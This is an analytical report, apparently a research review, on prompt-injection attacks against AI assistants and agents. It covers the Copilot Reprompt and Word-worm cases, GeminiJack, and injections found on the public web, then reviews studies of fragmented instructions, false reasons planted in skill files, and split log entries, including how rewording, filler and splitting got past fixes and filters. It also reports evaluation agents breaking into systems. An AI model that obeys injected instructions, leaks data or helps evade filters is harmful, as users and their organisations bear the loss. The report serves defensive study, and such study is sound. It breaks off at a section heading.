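According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability*, the security company Varonis found that Copilot's safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request. An attack called Reprompt exploited this by telling Copilot to repeat each action, and the second attempt succeeded. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, so the attack used several payloads.

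But the repetition defeated the safeguard, and a single payload could have included the instruction to repeat. The attack also started with a clicked link rather than a document. According to *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*, it worked only against Copilot Personal. Microsoft has changed the product to prevent the attack.

### One file that infects or exposes others

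An attack can involve many files even when the attacker writes only one. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid text in a Word document that Copilot for Word later used as a source. The text contained instructions to alter the document Copilot was drafting and to copy the hidden text into it. Copilot halved the figures in a financial report and copied the instructions into it. When Måløy used that report as a source for another document, the same thing happened without the original file.

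According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot can find an infected file while searching the victim's OneDrive for relevant material, so the victim does not have to attach it. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so Copilot can read small white text on a white page as easily as any other text.

This attack takes several steps, but it isn't split across files, because every infected document contains the complete instructions. A per-file check that recognises them can therefore break the chain at any point. However, copying changes the instructions' apparent source. After the first step they are in a colleague's report, so a check that covers only files from outside the company would miss them.

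Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new editing feature blocked the original wording in early April, but Måløy got a reworded version through on the same day he confirmed the fix. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and the next day Måløy reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July but left out the prompts he had used. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes him as writing that Microsoft's fixes blocked the specific payloads he had reported but not the broader class of attack.

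Microsoft said publicly that it had addressed the reported findings, which is compatible with Måløy's account. Topfer (2026), in *Hidden instructions in the document*, points out that the demonstration covered only two generations of documents. As of early August 2026, nobody had independently reproduced it or reported criminal use. If Måløy's results hold, rewording a single file got past both of Microsoft's fixes.

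The Google cases also started from one poisoned file. In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's documents to answer employees' questions. Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in a Google Doc. A routine search by an employee was enough to trigger it. The assistant then looked for confidential material and put what it found into a request for an externally hosted image.

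In response, Google separated Gemini Enterprise from a related service, Vertex AI Search, and changed how both retrieve and index content, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise*.

Rehberger had earlier found a similar weakness in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies. According to Willison's *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*, instructions in one source document could make the tool leak other private data through an image address. Google fixed the weakness after Rehberger published it. Each attack involved several files, but all except one belonged to the victim, so neither tested whether a guardrail can recognise an instruction split between files.

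### Injections that people have found in the wild

Surveys of real attacks have mostly found simple injections on single pages. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matching pages, and checked the results by hand. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some told agents to delete a user's files.

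Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google judged them unsophisticated and found few signs that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The archive covers the public web, excluding most social media, and does not include the private folders and inboxes that document agents read.

The survey could also have missed split attacks because its search started from phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, which fragments written to look harmless would not contain. One page did try to lure agents to a second page that streamed endless text to waste their resources. This resembles the two-page route in the Devin demonstration, but the page was apparently meant to deter AI agents rather than take control of them.

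The security company Forcepoint also searched for known phrases and found injections that tried to make agents send money through PayPal or Stripe. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Shared templates show that attackers reuse text, but not that the pages work together against one agent.

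Later reports describe more kinds of target. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. If the assistant obeyed, its summary could present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The campaign targeted both the reader and the assistant, but the whole injection was in one message.

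Attackers also put instructions in the software that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool) appeared in 22% of MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data, and 26% of agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they do not measure how common such attacks are overall.

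Some real injections are designed to take effect later. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put more than 50 prompts meant to plant content in an assistant's memory behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. As in the Einstein biography, one input could influence later conversations.

The closest account of a staged attack by criminals comes from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. An unnamed company had AI agents reading its security logs. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, which made an agent stop recording their activity for a time. This first instruction was enough to hide them, and a later hidden message only told the agent to resume normal work.

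None of the three incidents that OWASP highlighted in its review of the third quarter of 2026 involved a split document injection either. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* lists them: OpenAI evaluation agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, malware spread through software packages, and a Claude evaluation agent published a malicious package.

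## An instruction split into fragments that the agent puts back together

Rehberger's demonstration showed that a split instruction could hijack Devin, but not how often it would work or how much the splitting helped. Michael Lee and three colleagues studied both questions in *Divide and Inject*, using seven models with access to tools. Agents often reassembled an instruction from two fragments and carried it out, and some did so far more often than they obeyed the same instruction in one piece. The advantage of splitting was large when both fragments were in one long text but much smaller when they were in separate texts, as they would be in a multi-file attack. The tests included no guardrail, so they measure how readily agents act on fragments, but not whether fragments get past a filter.

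### Requests that a model has to infer

The experiment builds on research into a different attack, in which the user is the attacker and wants help that the model would normally refuse. Chhabra and colleagues describe a form of payload splitting in which the user spreads the harmful content over several innocent-looking inputs.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this weakens refusals. Three of the six researchers also worked on *Divide and Inject*, so the two studies are not independent.

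Fu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and presented each one in four ways. In the control condition, the text contained the whole request word for word. In the other three, a language model had divided the same goal into fragments:

- Two fragments complemented each other. One might give an action without its target, and the other the target without the action.
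- Three fragments formed a chain, in which each depended on the one before.
- Four fragments also required the model to work out a connecting idea that none of them stated.

Every version ended with the same neutral question asking the model to describe the procedure that the inserted facts implied. The researchers ran each version alone and inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the original harmful request. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it scored 5. The table gives the share of replies that were safe by this measure, averaged over 15 models.

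| Surrounding text | Whole request | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Splitting the request lowered the safe share by an average of 44 percentage points across the three kinds of split when there was no surrounding text (95% confidence interval: 40 to 48). At both longer lengths, the drop was about 53 points. The pattern also held for three models on all 520 AdvBench requests and for two models on requests from another collection.

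When a request was split into two fragments within 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-5.2 was safe in 82% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 79%, but Gemini 3 Flash in only 2%. Gemini 3 Flash's safe rate had also dropped to 55% on whole requests at that length, so the long text alone accounted for part of its failure.

A model that could not join the fragments would have looked safe in this test, because it would have had no harmful goal to fulfil. To check for this, Fu and colleagues split harmless goals in the same ways and tested whether three of the models could reconstruct them. The models succeeded at least 95% of the time in every fragmented condition. Models have trouble with instructions spread over many turns, but they do not seem to have this trouble when all the pieces are in one context and the user asks for them to be combined.

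The models were worse at judging what they had put together. Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, a small open model, and found that in 73% of cases at low reasoning effort, it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful. At high effort, this fell to 13%. More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-oss-120b, whose share of safe responses at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high.

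These results support the hypothesis that training teaches models to refuse explicit requests more than requests they have to infer. In one small model, one method of additional safety training raised the share of safe responses to fragmented requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from under 2% to 41%.

A separate model checked all 300 sets of fragments and found that no fragment contained the full request, but 161 sets had at least one fragment with a recognisable hint of harm. A filter that read each fragment alone might have caught some of them.

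The comparison may also be flawed because the fragments could include technical details of the answer as well as parts of the request. A model that received the whole request had to supply the harmful procedure itself, while a model that received the fragments could sometimes restate what it had read. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much of the answer the model was given.

Fu and colleagues' test differs from an indirect injection against a document agent mainly in that the user asks for the fragments to be combined. In an indirect injection, the user has asked for something else, such as a comparison of bids, so the attacker has to put the request to combine the fragments in the document and get the agent to follow it.

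### How *Divide and Inject* builds its attack

The attack consists of the filler, the cue and the two fragments introduced earlier. Lee and colleagues divide details such as the action, the target, the tool and the data between the fragments, and neither can state the complete instruction. A shared label marks the fragments as belonging together, and the cue must not add any detail about the goal.

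In the main test, the agent retrieves the fragments and the cue in a single piece of content. The fragments are at random points in thousands of tokens of filler, and the cue comes at the end. Chang and colleagues would class this as a single-payload attack, and a per-file check would receive the fragments and the cue together.

An automated search then revises the attack. It runs the agent on several versions, and a judge model rates how far each version got and explains what went wrong. Another model uses the explanations to rewrite the fragments and the cue but leaves the filler and the positions unchanged. The search ends when the attack succeeds or progress stalls, after at most 129 runs of the agent.

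The attacker in this setup cannot look inside the model but can observe every tool call and its effects. A bidder could not observe these in the buyer's own agent, but might be able to in a copy of the same product, if they could guess how the buyer had configured it.

The test used simulated email, GitHub and Slack accounts, with three ordinary user tasks in each. Lee and colleagues paired every task with nine attacker goals: three that stole data, three that damaged a reputation and three that deleted data. This gave 81 task-goal pairs for each model.

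The main comparison was with an explicit attack modelled on Trojan Hippo, an attack on agents' long-term memory. It used the same tasks, goals, search and feedback, but it stated the whole instruction and had no filler. This largely meets the condition of equal attacker effort, although the same number of runs takes more compute in the fragmented version because the agent has to process far more text.

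### Results on seven models

With 8,000 tokens of filler, the fragmented attack succeeded on an average of 61.4% of pairs, compared with 32.8% for the explicit attack. Fixed fragments that no search had revised succeeded on 5.1%.

| Model | Explicit instruction, same search | Fragments in one text | User's task completed despite fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 53.1% |
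| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 53.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 46.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 58.0% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 49.4% |

Fragmented instructions succeeded more often than explicit ones on every model, by margins ranging from one case out of 81 on GPT-4.1 to 50 cases on Qwen. Qwen had resisted most explicit instructions, so its refusal of an instruction given whole did not reliably predict how it would respond to one split into fragments.

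GPT-5.6-Luna resisted both versions much better than the other models. The fragments succeeded in seven of 81 cases, all in email, and the explicit instruction succeeded in one. With 16,000 tokens of filler, the fragments succeeded in 12. Chang and colleagues' reworded single-payload attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time on the same model, but on a different benchmark.

The fragments' average lead over the explicit instruction also varied by setting, from 38 percentage points in email and 39 in Slack to only 8.5 in GitHub. When the goal was to steal data from GitHub, the explicit instruction did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%.

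The main result probably isn't due to chance in the search. Lee and colleagues repeated both searches three times on GPT-5.1, Qwen, Gemma and Muse-Glimmer. The fragmented attack did much better on every model, with averages of 66% to 91%, compared with 8% to 43% for the explicit attack. They did not retest GPT-5.6-Luna.

In the 61.4% figure, a pair counts as a success if any version works during the search, so the figure is not the chance that a single poisoned email will work. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 129 runs would produce at least one success 73% of the time. The explicit attack was allowed the same number of runs, so its result can be compared fairly with the 61.4%. The fixed fragments were not, so the difference between 5.1% and 61.4% may come partly from more attempts and not only from better wording.

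Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which attacks had succeeded, based on the agent's tool calls and the final state of the accounts. For an attack to count as successful, the data involved only had to relate clearly to what the attacker wanted. They do not report checking GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgements, but any leniency would probably have affected both attacks.

The agents completed the user's own task in about half the cases, so a user would often have seen no obvious sign of trouble. The paper gives no completion rate without an attack, so it doesn't show how much the injection disrupted the agents' work.

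### Fragments only worked with filler

The fragmented attack differed from the explicit one in both dividing the instruction and adding filler. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues tested complete and divided instructions, each with and without 8,000 tokens of filler, and ran a full search for each combination. They used the four models on which the fragmented attack had gained most over the explicit one.

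| Model | Complete, no filler | Complete, with filler | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Average | 29.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler slightly reduced the average success of complete instructions, so filler alone does not explain the gain. The fair test of splitting compares versions with the same amount of filler, and there the fragments' success rate was 50 percentage points higher.

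Splitting the instruction without adding filler made the attack less effective. The fragments failed in all 324 cases, even though the search could revise them repeatedly. For these models, splitting an instruction is therefore not enough to get an agent to obey it.

The 0% success rate is also surprising, because two labelled fragments next to a request to combine them are not very different from a complete instruction, which worked in 29.3% of cases. Lee and colleagues do not explain it. One untested possibility is that a short message containing only labelled pieces and an order to assemble them looks contrived, whereas in a long document the agent treats assembling them as part of the reading.

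Fu and colleagues' results make it less likely that the models were unable to join the fragments. In their test, the user asked the model to combine the fragments, which weakened refusals even with no surrounding text. In *Divide and Inject*, the request to combine them came from a third party's text. The filler may therefore affect whether the agent follows that request more than whether it can understand the fragments.

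The researchers selected the four models with the largest gains, which limits how far the result applies and explains why their average of 75.3% is higher than the 61.4% for all seven. It is unknown whether fragments without filler would also fail on GPT-4.1 and Ministral, which follow explicit instructions more readily.

An attacker would not need much filler. Across all seven models, attacks succeeded 54.1% of the time on average with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. Two thousand tokens is about three pages, which is short for a supplier's bid. Success rose steadily with more filler only in Slack, from 40% at the shortest length to 60% at the longest.

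### What happened when a fragment was missing

A cue that asks an agent to follow hidden instructions might make the agent misbehave regardless of what the fragments contain. To test this, Lee and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on the same four models, replaced one or both fragments with neutral filler of equal length, and ran each altered attack three times.

The cue alone never worked. With the cue and one fragment, success rates ranged from 0% to 29.3% (Gemma in email), depending on the model, the setting and which fragment remained. The attacks therefore usually needed both fragments, but the agent sometimes acted on just one, apparently filling in the rest from context.

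The attack's rules forbid a complete instruction in either fragment, but they do not guarantee that each fragment is harmless. A filter that checks each file separately might still recognise a fragment that is specific enough for an agent to act on.

The drop may also be overstated. An original attack needed to succeed only once to be included in the test, and the researchers do not report how often the intact attacks worked when repeated. Some altered attacks may have failed because the originals were already unreliable.

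### Fragments in separate tool outputs

In the version of the experiment closest to a multi-file attack, the two fragments appeared in separate tool outputs, much as they would if an agent opened the supplier's bid and then the annex.

Lee and colleagues also repeated each fragment three times in its own output and added to the first output a short primer that encouraged the agent to remember and combine related information. The cue was in the last output. The primer and the cue gave no details of the goal, and the search revised both along with the fragments.

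Average success was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000. The table compares these results with the explicit attack that used the same search, and with whichever of four explicit attacks did best on each model. The four were the Trojan Hippo version and three other automated methods, TAP, AgentVigil and IterInject.

| Model | Explicit, same search | Best of four explicit attacks | Separate outputs, 8,000 tokens | Separate outputs, 16,000 tokens |
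|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 17.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 38.3% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 47.6% |

When 8,000 tokens of filler separated the fragments, they beat the explicit attack that used the same search on four models, matched it on Gemma, and did worse on Qwen and GPT-5.6-Luna. Their average lead was about eight percentage points, compared with nearly 29 when both fragments were in one text.

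Even that lead disappears if the attacker can choose the best explicit method for each model. The best explicit attacks succeeded in 233 of 567 cases, and the separated fragments in 231. Choosing the best of four methods after seeing the results favours the explicit attacks, but a real attacker could also try several. With 16,000 tokens of filler, the separated fragments led by 6.5 points on average, mostly because of GPT-5.1 and Muse-Glimmer.

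Separating the fragments lowered the attack's success rate on two models and raised it on two others. The rate fell from 71.6% with both fragments in one text to 3.7% with them apart on Qwen, and from 91.4% to 37.0% on Gemma. It rose by 12 and 23 points on GPT-4.1 and Ministral, respectively. The primer and the repetition, which were meant to help the agent connect the fragments, may explain the rises. If they also helped on Qwen and Gemma, separation alone would have lowered the success rate even further on those models.

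The models that followed separated fragments were largely those that followed explicit instructions. At 8,000 tokens, the seven models rank in the same order in both columns, from Ministral at the top to GPT-5.6-Luna at the bottom. One possible reason is that the cue is an explicit instruction from an outsider, so a model that resists such instructions would not start assembling the fragments. Seven models are too few to be sure, and Qwen's 71.6% with both fragments in one text shows that the cue does not always reveal the attack.

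Lee and colleagues did not test the closest control, a complete instruction with its filler spread over the same outputs. For four of the models, the complete instruction with 8,000 tokens of filler in one text is a rough substitute. Compared with that, the separated fragments succeeded much more often on GPT-5.1 and Muse-Glimmer, in just one more case on Gemma, and less often on Qwen.

### What a guardrail would have received

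Lee and colleagues ran all of these tests with no guardrail switched on, so their results cover only the guardrail-off half of the comparison set out earlier. They name stronger defences and a wider range of models as next steps.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the split attack lost its advantage because the agent rarely joined the parts. The opposite happened on most models when the fragments were in one long text. When the fragments were in separate outputs, the loss was severe on Qwen and absent on GPT-4.1, so the effect of splitting the instruction this way depends on the agent.

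When both fragments were in one text, splitting the instruction would not have hidden anything from a per-file check. When the fragments were in separate outputs, a filter would have examined each one on its own, but it would also have examined the cue in the last output. The search rewarded cues that the agent noticed and followed, and it did not reward making them inconspicuous. A filter that caught the cue might have stopped the attack without recognising either fragment.

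The researchers kept the cue throughout the removal test and never ran the two fragments without it, so it is unknown whether removing the cue alone would stop the attack. The supplier's bid and annex from the earlier example contain no cue, so the results for labelled fragments do not show how often that attack would succeed.

Biswas's findings suggest both that a filter could help and that it could miss attacks. A search for attacks that get past a filter and still work on the agent might find fewer of them, because the agent tends not to follow wording that evades a detector. But filler could hide a cue from the filter, as coherent surrounding text hid instructions from ProtectAI-v2.

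A check on the agent's actions would have had as much evidence of an attack as when the instruction was explicit, because the agent still had to take a step such as sending protected data to an outsider or deleting a resource.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) focused more directly on filters in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Companies use language models to summarise server logs, and outsiders can influence some of what those logs contain. The researchers tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks were designed to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output.

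Ordinary injections succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. The researchers also split injections across several log entries, a technique they call Context Stitching, to get past filters that judge each entry separately. The split injections succeeded 76.4% of the time. If such a filter missed all of them, they would succeed more often than ordinary injections once the filter blocked more than about one in twelve of the ordinary ones.

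Karanjai and colleagues also combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks. Together these reduced attacks by 90.4%, and 8.4% still got through. These combined figures do not show how much of the protection came from filtering entries, the layer that Context Stitching was designed to evade.

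## A false reason in one file and the harmful action in another

In *Divide and Inject*, the agent had to assemble the harmful instruction from two fragments. An attacker can also put the whole instruction in one file and a false reason for obeying it in another. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on skill files, which agents load as instructions. The attack, CoordPoison, succeeded in 44% to 76% of the cases in which a single file had failed. But a single file seems to have been enough in more than half of all cases, and the false reason added little on two of the three models.

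### Files that an agent should obey

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. At startup, the agent receives only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads its main instruction file and opens other files in the folder as needed. Anyone can write a skill, and developers share them through public marketplaces.

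A supplier's bid has no authority over the agent that reads it, but users install a skill so that the agent will follow it. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, point out that the common defence of looking for instructions hidden in data cannot work when the whole file consists of instructions. A filter for skills has to tell bad instructions from good ones, which often requires information that isn't in the file. For example, an instruction to back up every edited presentation to a certain server could be company policy or theft, depending on whether the company runs the server.

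*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks through a single malicious skill succeeded up to 80% of the time in tests against leading models. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust, or to audit them thoroughly first.

### How CoordPoison divides the attack

The attacker controls two skills that the user's task calls on in turn, such as one that writes a report and another that converts it to PDF. The first skill leads the agent to write an ordinary-looking note in its workspace while it does the first part of the task. The second skill openly includes a command to run a harmful script and gives the note as the reason for running it. Because the agent wrote the note itself, nothing marks the reason as coming from an outsider.

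One payload therefore contains the whole harmful action. The attack counts as multi-file here only if the agent also needs the reason in the other file, and Wu and colleagues' own tests show that it often acts without it.

In the bid comparison, one file would have to make the agent record that the buyer had approved sharing the results, and another would contain a request to email the summary, citing that approval. A document agent should ignore both requests, so success rates for skills may overstate how well the same attack would work with uploaded documents.

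Wu and colleagues collected 62 pairs of skills from public repositories and from the skills bundled with OpenAI's Codex. They kept a pair only if the second skill used the first skill's output in each of three clean runs. They combined each pair with each of seven harmful scripts from earlier benchmarks, which made 434 cases. (They call the scripts payloads, but this report uses that word differently.) Some scripts collected system information or the device's location, and others overwrote project files or downloaded and ran more code. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a sandbox with several models.

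For each case, the researchers first tried a single-file attack, changing only the second skill so that it presented the script as a required first step. If the agent ran the script, they dropped the case. For the remaining cases, GPT-5.5 wrote the two-file version and revised it after each failure, for up to 12 rounds, based on a diagnosis of where the attack had failed. An attack counted as successful only if the agent ran the script, finished the user's task, and wrote and read the note along the way.

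### Success where a single file had failed

The table gives the main results. Its second and last columns assume that the single file worked in every case that the screening removed.

| Model | Single file worked, of 434 cases | Cases left | Two-file attack worked | Success rate in cases left | Either attack worked, of 434 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 168 | 128 | 76.2% | 91% |
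| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 203 | 104 | 51.2% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 189 | 84 | 44.4% | 76% |

The success rates that Wu and colleagues emphasise cover only the harder cases, where a single-file attack had failed. A single-file attack would have succeeded in more than half of the full set without any revision. Trying the two-file attack on the remaining cases raised the overall success rate by 19 to 29 percentage points. Splitting the attack across two files contributed at most that much, because the increase also reflects the revisions and extra attempts.

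On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success of the two-file attack also depended on the script. The attack worked in 50 of 53 cases with scripts from one benchmark and in 78 of 115 with scripts from the other. The researchers suggest that the second set was more openly dangerous and so triggered the model's safety training more often. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack worked about equally often with both sets.

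Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the user's task, so the 100% task completion rate they present as evidence of stealth mostly follows from that definition.

### How much the first file adds

The researchers reran the attack with some parts removed to find out which ones mattered. Their reported percentages fit samples of about 128, 104 and 84 cases, which match the numbers of successes in the main test, so they seem to have rerun only attacks that had already worked.

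| Version of the attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 68.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Without the first file's false reason | 63.3% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Without the second file's appeal to the note | 10.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| Single-file attack | 17.5% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Between a third and a half of the full attacks failed when repeated. The main test gave each attack many chances and stopped at the first success, so it overstates how reliably a finished attack works. Assuming the attacks that failed in the main test would fail again, a finished attack would work on a single run in roughly 52%, 28% and 23% of the screened cases on the three models.

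The bottom row also weakens the main comparison. The single-file attack had failed in all of these cases during screening, but it succeeded in 17% to 39% of them when the researchers retried it. In many of the screened cases, therefore, a single file could work but happened to fail the first time.

Further attempts with the single-file attack might have succeeded in many of those cases without any splitting. The two-file attack had up to 12 rounds of revision and the single-file attack had none. Twelve independent tries with a 17.5% chance each would succeed at least once 90% of the time. The real chance surely differs between cases and may be close to zero in some, so retrying would succeed in fewer than 90% of them. *Skill-Inject* shows how much repeated attempts can help single-file attacks. When Schmotz and colleagues counted an injection as successful if any of five varied runs worked,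 success exceeded 50% for most models.

The second row isolates the first file's contribution most directly, because it removes only that file's false reason and keeps the refined second file. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full attack led the single-file attack by 51 percentage points, and removing the false reason reduced that lead by only 5 points. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it reduced a 14-point lead by 2 points. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced a 23-point lead by 21 points, so the first file accounted for nearly the whole lead on that model.

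In the third row, where the first file gives the reason but the second file doesn't appeal to it, success on GLM-5.3-Flash was about 10 points higher than with the single file. Either reason seems to have been nearly enough on that model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first file's reason did not help without the second file's appeal to it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nothing told the agent to consult the note.

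The test probably makes the first file look more useful than it is, for two reasons. The researchers chose cases in which the full attack had worked. And when they removed the first file's reason, the second file still referred to a note that no longer supported it. A single file refined on its own would not have this weakness. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to dismiss because the difference was 18 cases out of 84.

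Some other attacks depend much more on having all their parts. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) spread a harmful goal over three skills, and undoing any one of the changes cut the success rate to 13–18%. However, they had included only cases that seemed to need every change.

### The same attacks on other models

Wu and colleagues also tried the attacks that had worked on each of the three models, unchanged, on two others. They compared these attacks with single-file attacks on the same cases.

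| Attacks developed on | Tested on | Single file | Two files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M3 | 64.8% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MiniMax-M3 | 74.0% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 92.9% |

The two-file attack did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 42 percentage points. The smallest margin, on GPT-5.5, was four cases out of 128. The attacks did not depend on quirks of the model they were refined against.

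The comparison again favours the two-file attack, because each of its versions had been refined and had already worked on one model, while the single files were unrefined and had failed on that model. The single files still succeeded in more than half of the cases in every comparison. GPT-5.5 had also written the two-file attacks, which may have made it more susceptible to them than other models would be.

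A single-file version that put a command in the second skill without explanation never worked on either model. Some stated reason therefore seems necessary, but the other single-file results show that it can usually go in the same file as the command.

### Why two sessions worked better than one

In another test, the researchers split the user's task between two sessions with a shared workspace. In the first session, the agent did the first part and wrote the note. In the second, it started afresh, found the note and did the rest. Success rose from 68.3% to 95.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 53.8% to 60.6% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 52.4% to 63.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

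Wu and colleagues call this the "fait accompli" effect. Within one session, the agent writes the note and then decides whether to run the script, so it has a chance to notice that the two belong to one scheme. In a new session, the note is already part of the workspace, and the agent only has to decide whether to run the script.

The researchers also report a success rate that excludes runs in which the agent neither ran the script nor refused. This rate and the overall success rate imply that dividing the task cut refusals from about 38 to none on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from about 48 to 6 on GLM-5.3-Flash, and from about 40 to 10 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall success rose less on the last two models because the agents often neither ran the script nor refused, in about 35 of 104 runs on GLM-5.3-Flash and 21 of 84 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and colleagues attribute such runs to agents overlooking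 the instruction or never reaching it.

The agent in the second session had no record of the first, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it rarely refused. When the researchers gave it a summary of what had happened earlier, refusals stayed almost as rare, and the attack success rates were 90.6%, 62.5% and 60.7%. However, a summary could leave out the details that would have made the agent suspicious.

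Another set of results, apparently for the second session run alone, fits the researchers' account less well. The script ran in only 14.1%, 8.7% and 6.0% of cases, mostly because the agents never made a decision about it. When they did decide, they ran it in about 18 of 19, 9 of 11 and 5 of 6 runs. If no note existed in these runs, the agents cannot have been treating it as an established fact, and the shorter task may have made refusal less likely. There are too few of these runs to show which explanation is right. A better test would put the single-file attack in the second session of a divided task, which Wu and colleagues do not report doing.

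### Warnings in the prompt

The study's only defence was to warn the agent, in both the system prompt and the user's message, to inspect any script before running it and to skip anything that seemed unsafe or unrelated to the user's task.

The warning made little difference. On GPT-5.5, it lowered the success rate of the two-file attacks by 1 to 4 percentage points, and at least 91% still worked. On MiniMax-M3, it lowered the rate by 5 to 12.5 points. Warnings were far more effective in *INFUSE*, but the injections there came in outside content, while CoordPoison's came in files that the agents had good reason to follow.

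This result does not show that splitting helps an attack withstand warnings, because Wu and colleagues did not test the single-file attack with the same warning. They also argue that their attack exposes a weakness in checking skills one at a time, but they don't report testing such a check. A check of the second file alone would cover the full harmful command and the script. It might still approve them, since many legitimate skills include instructions to run scripts, but the same mistake is possible with the single-file attack.

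### When a false endorsement decides the outcome

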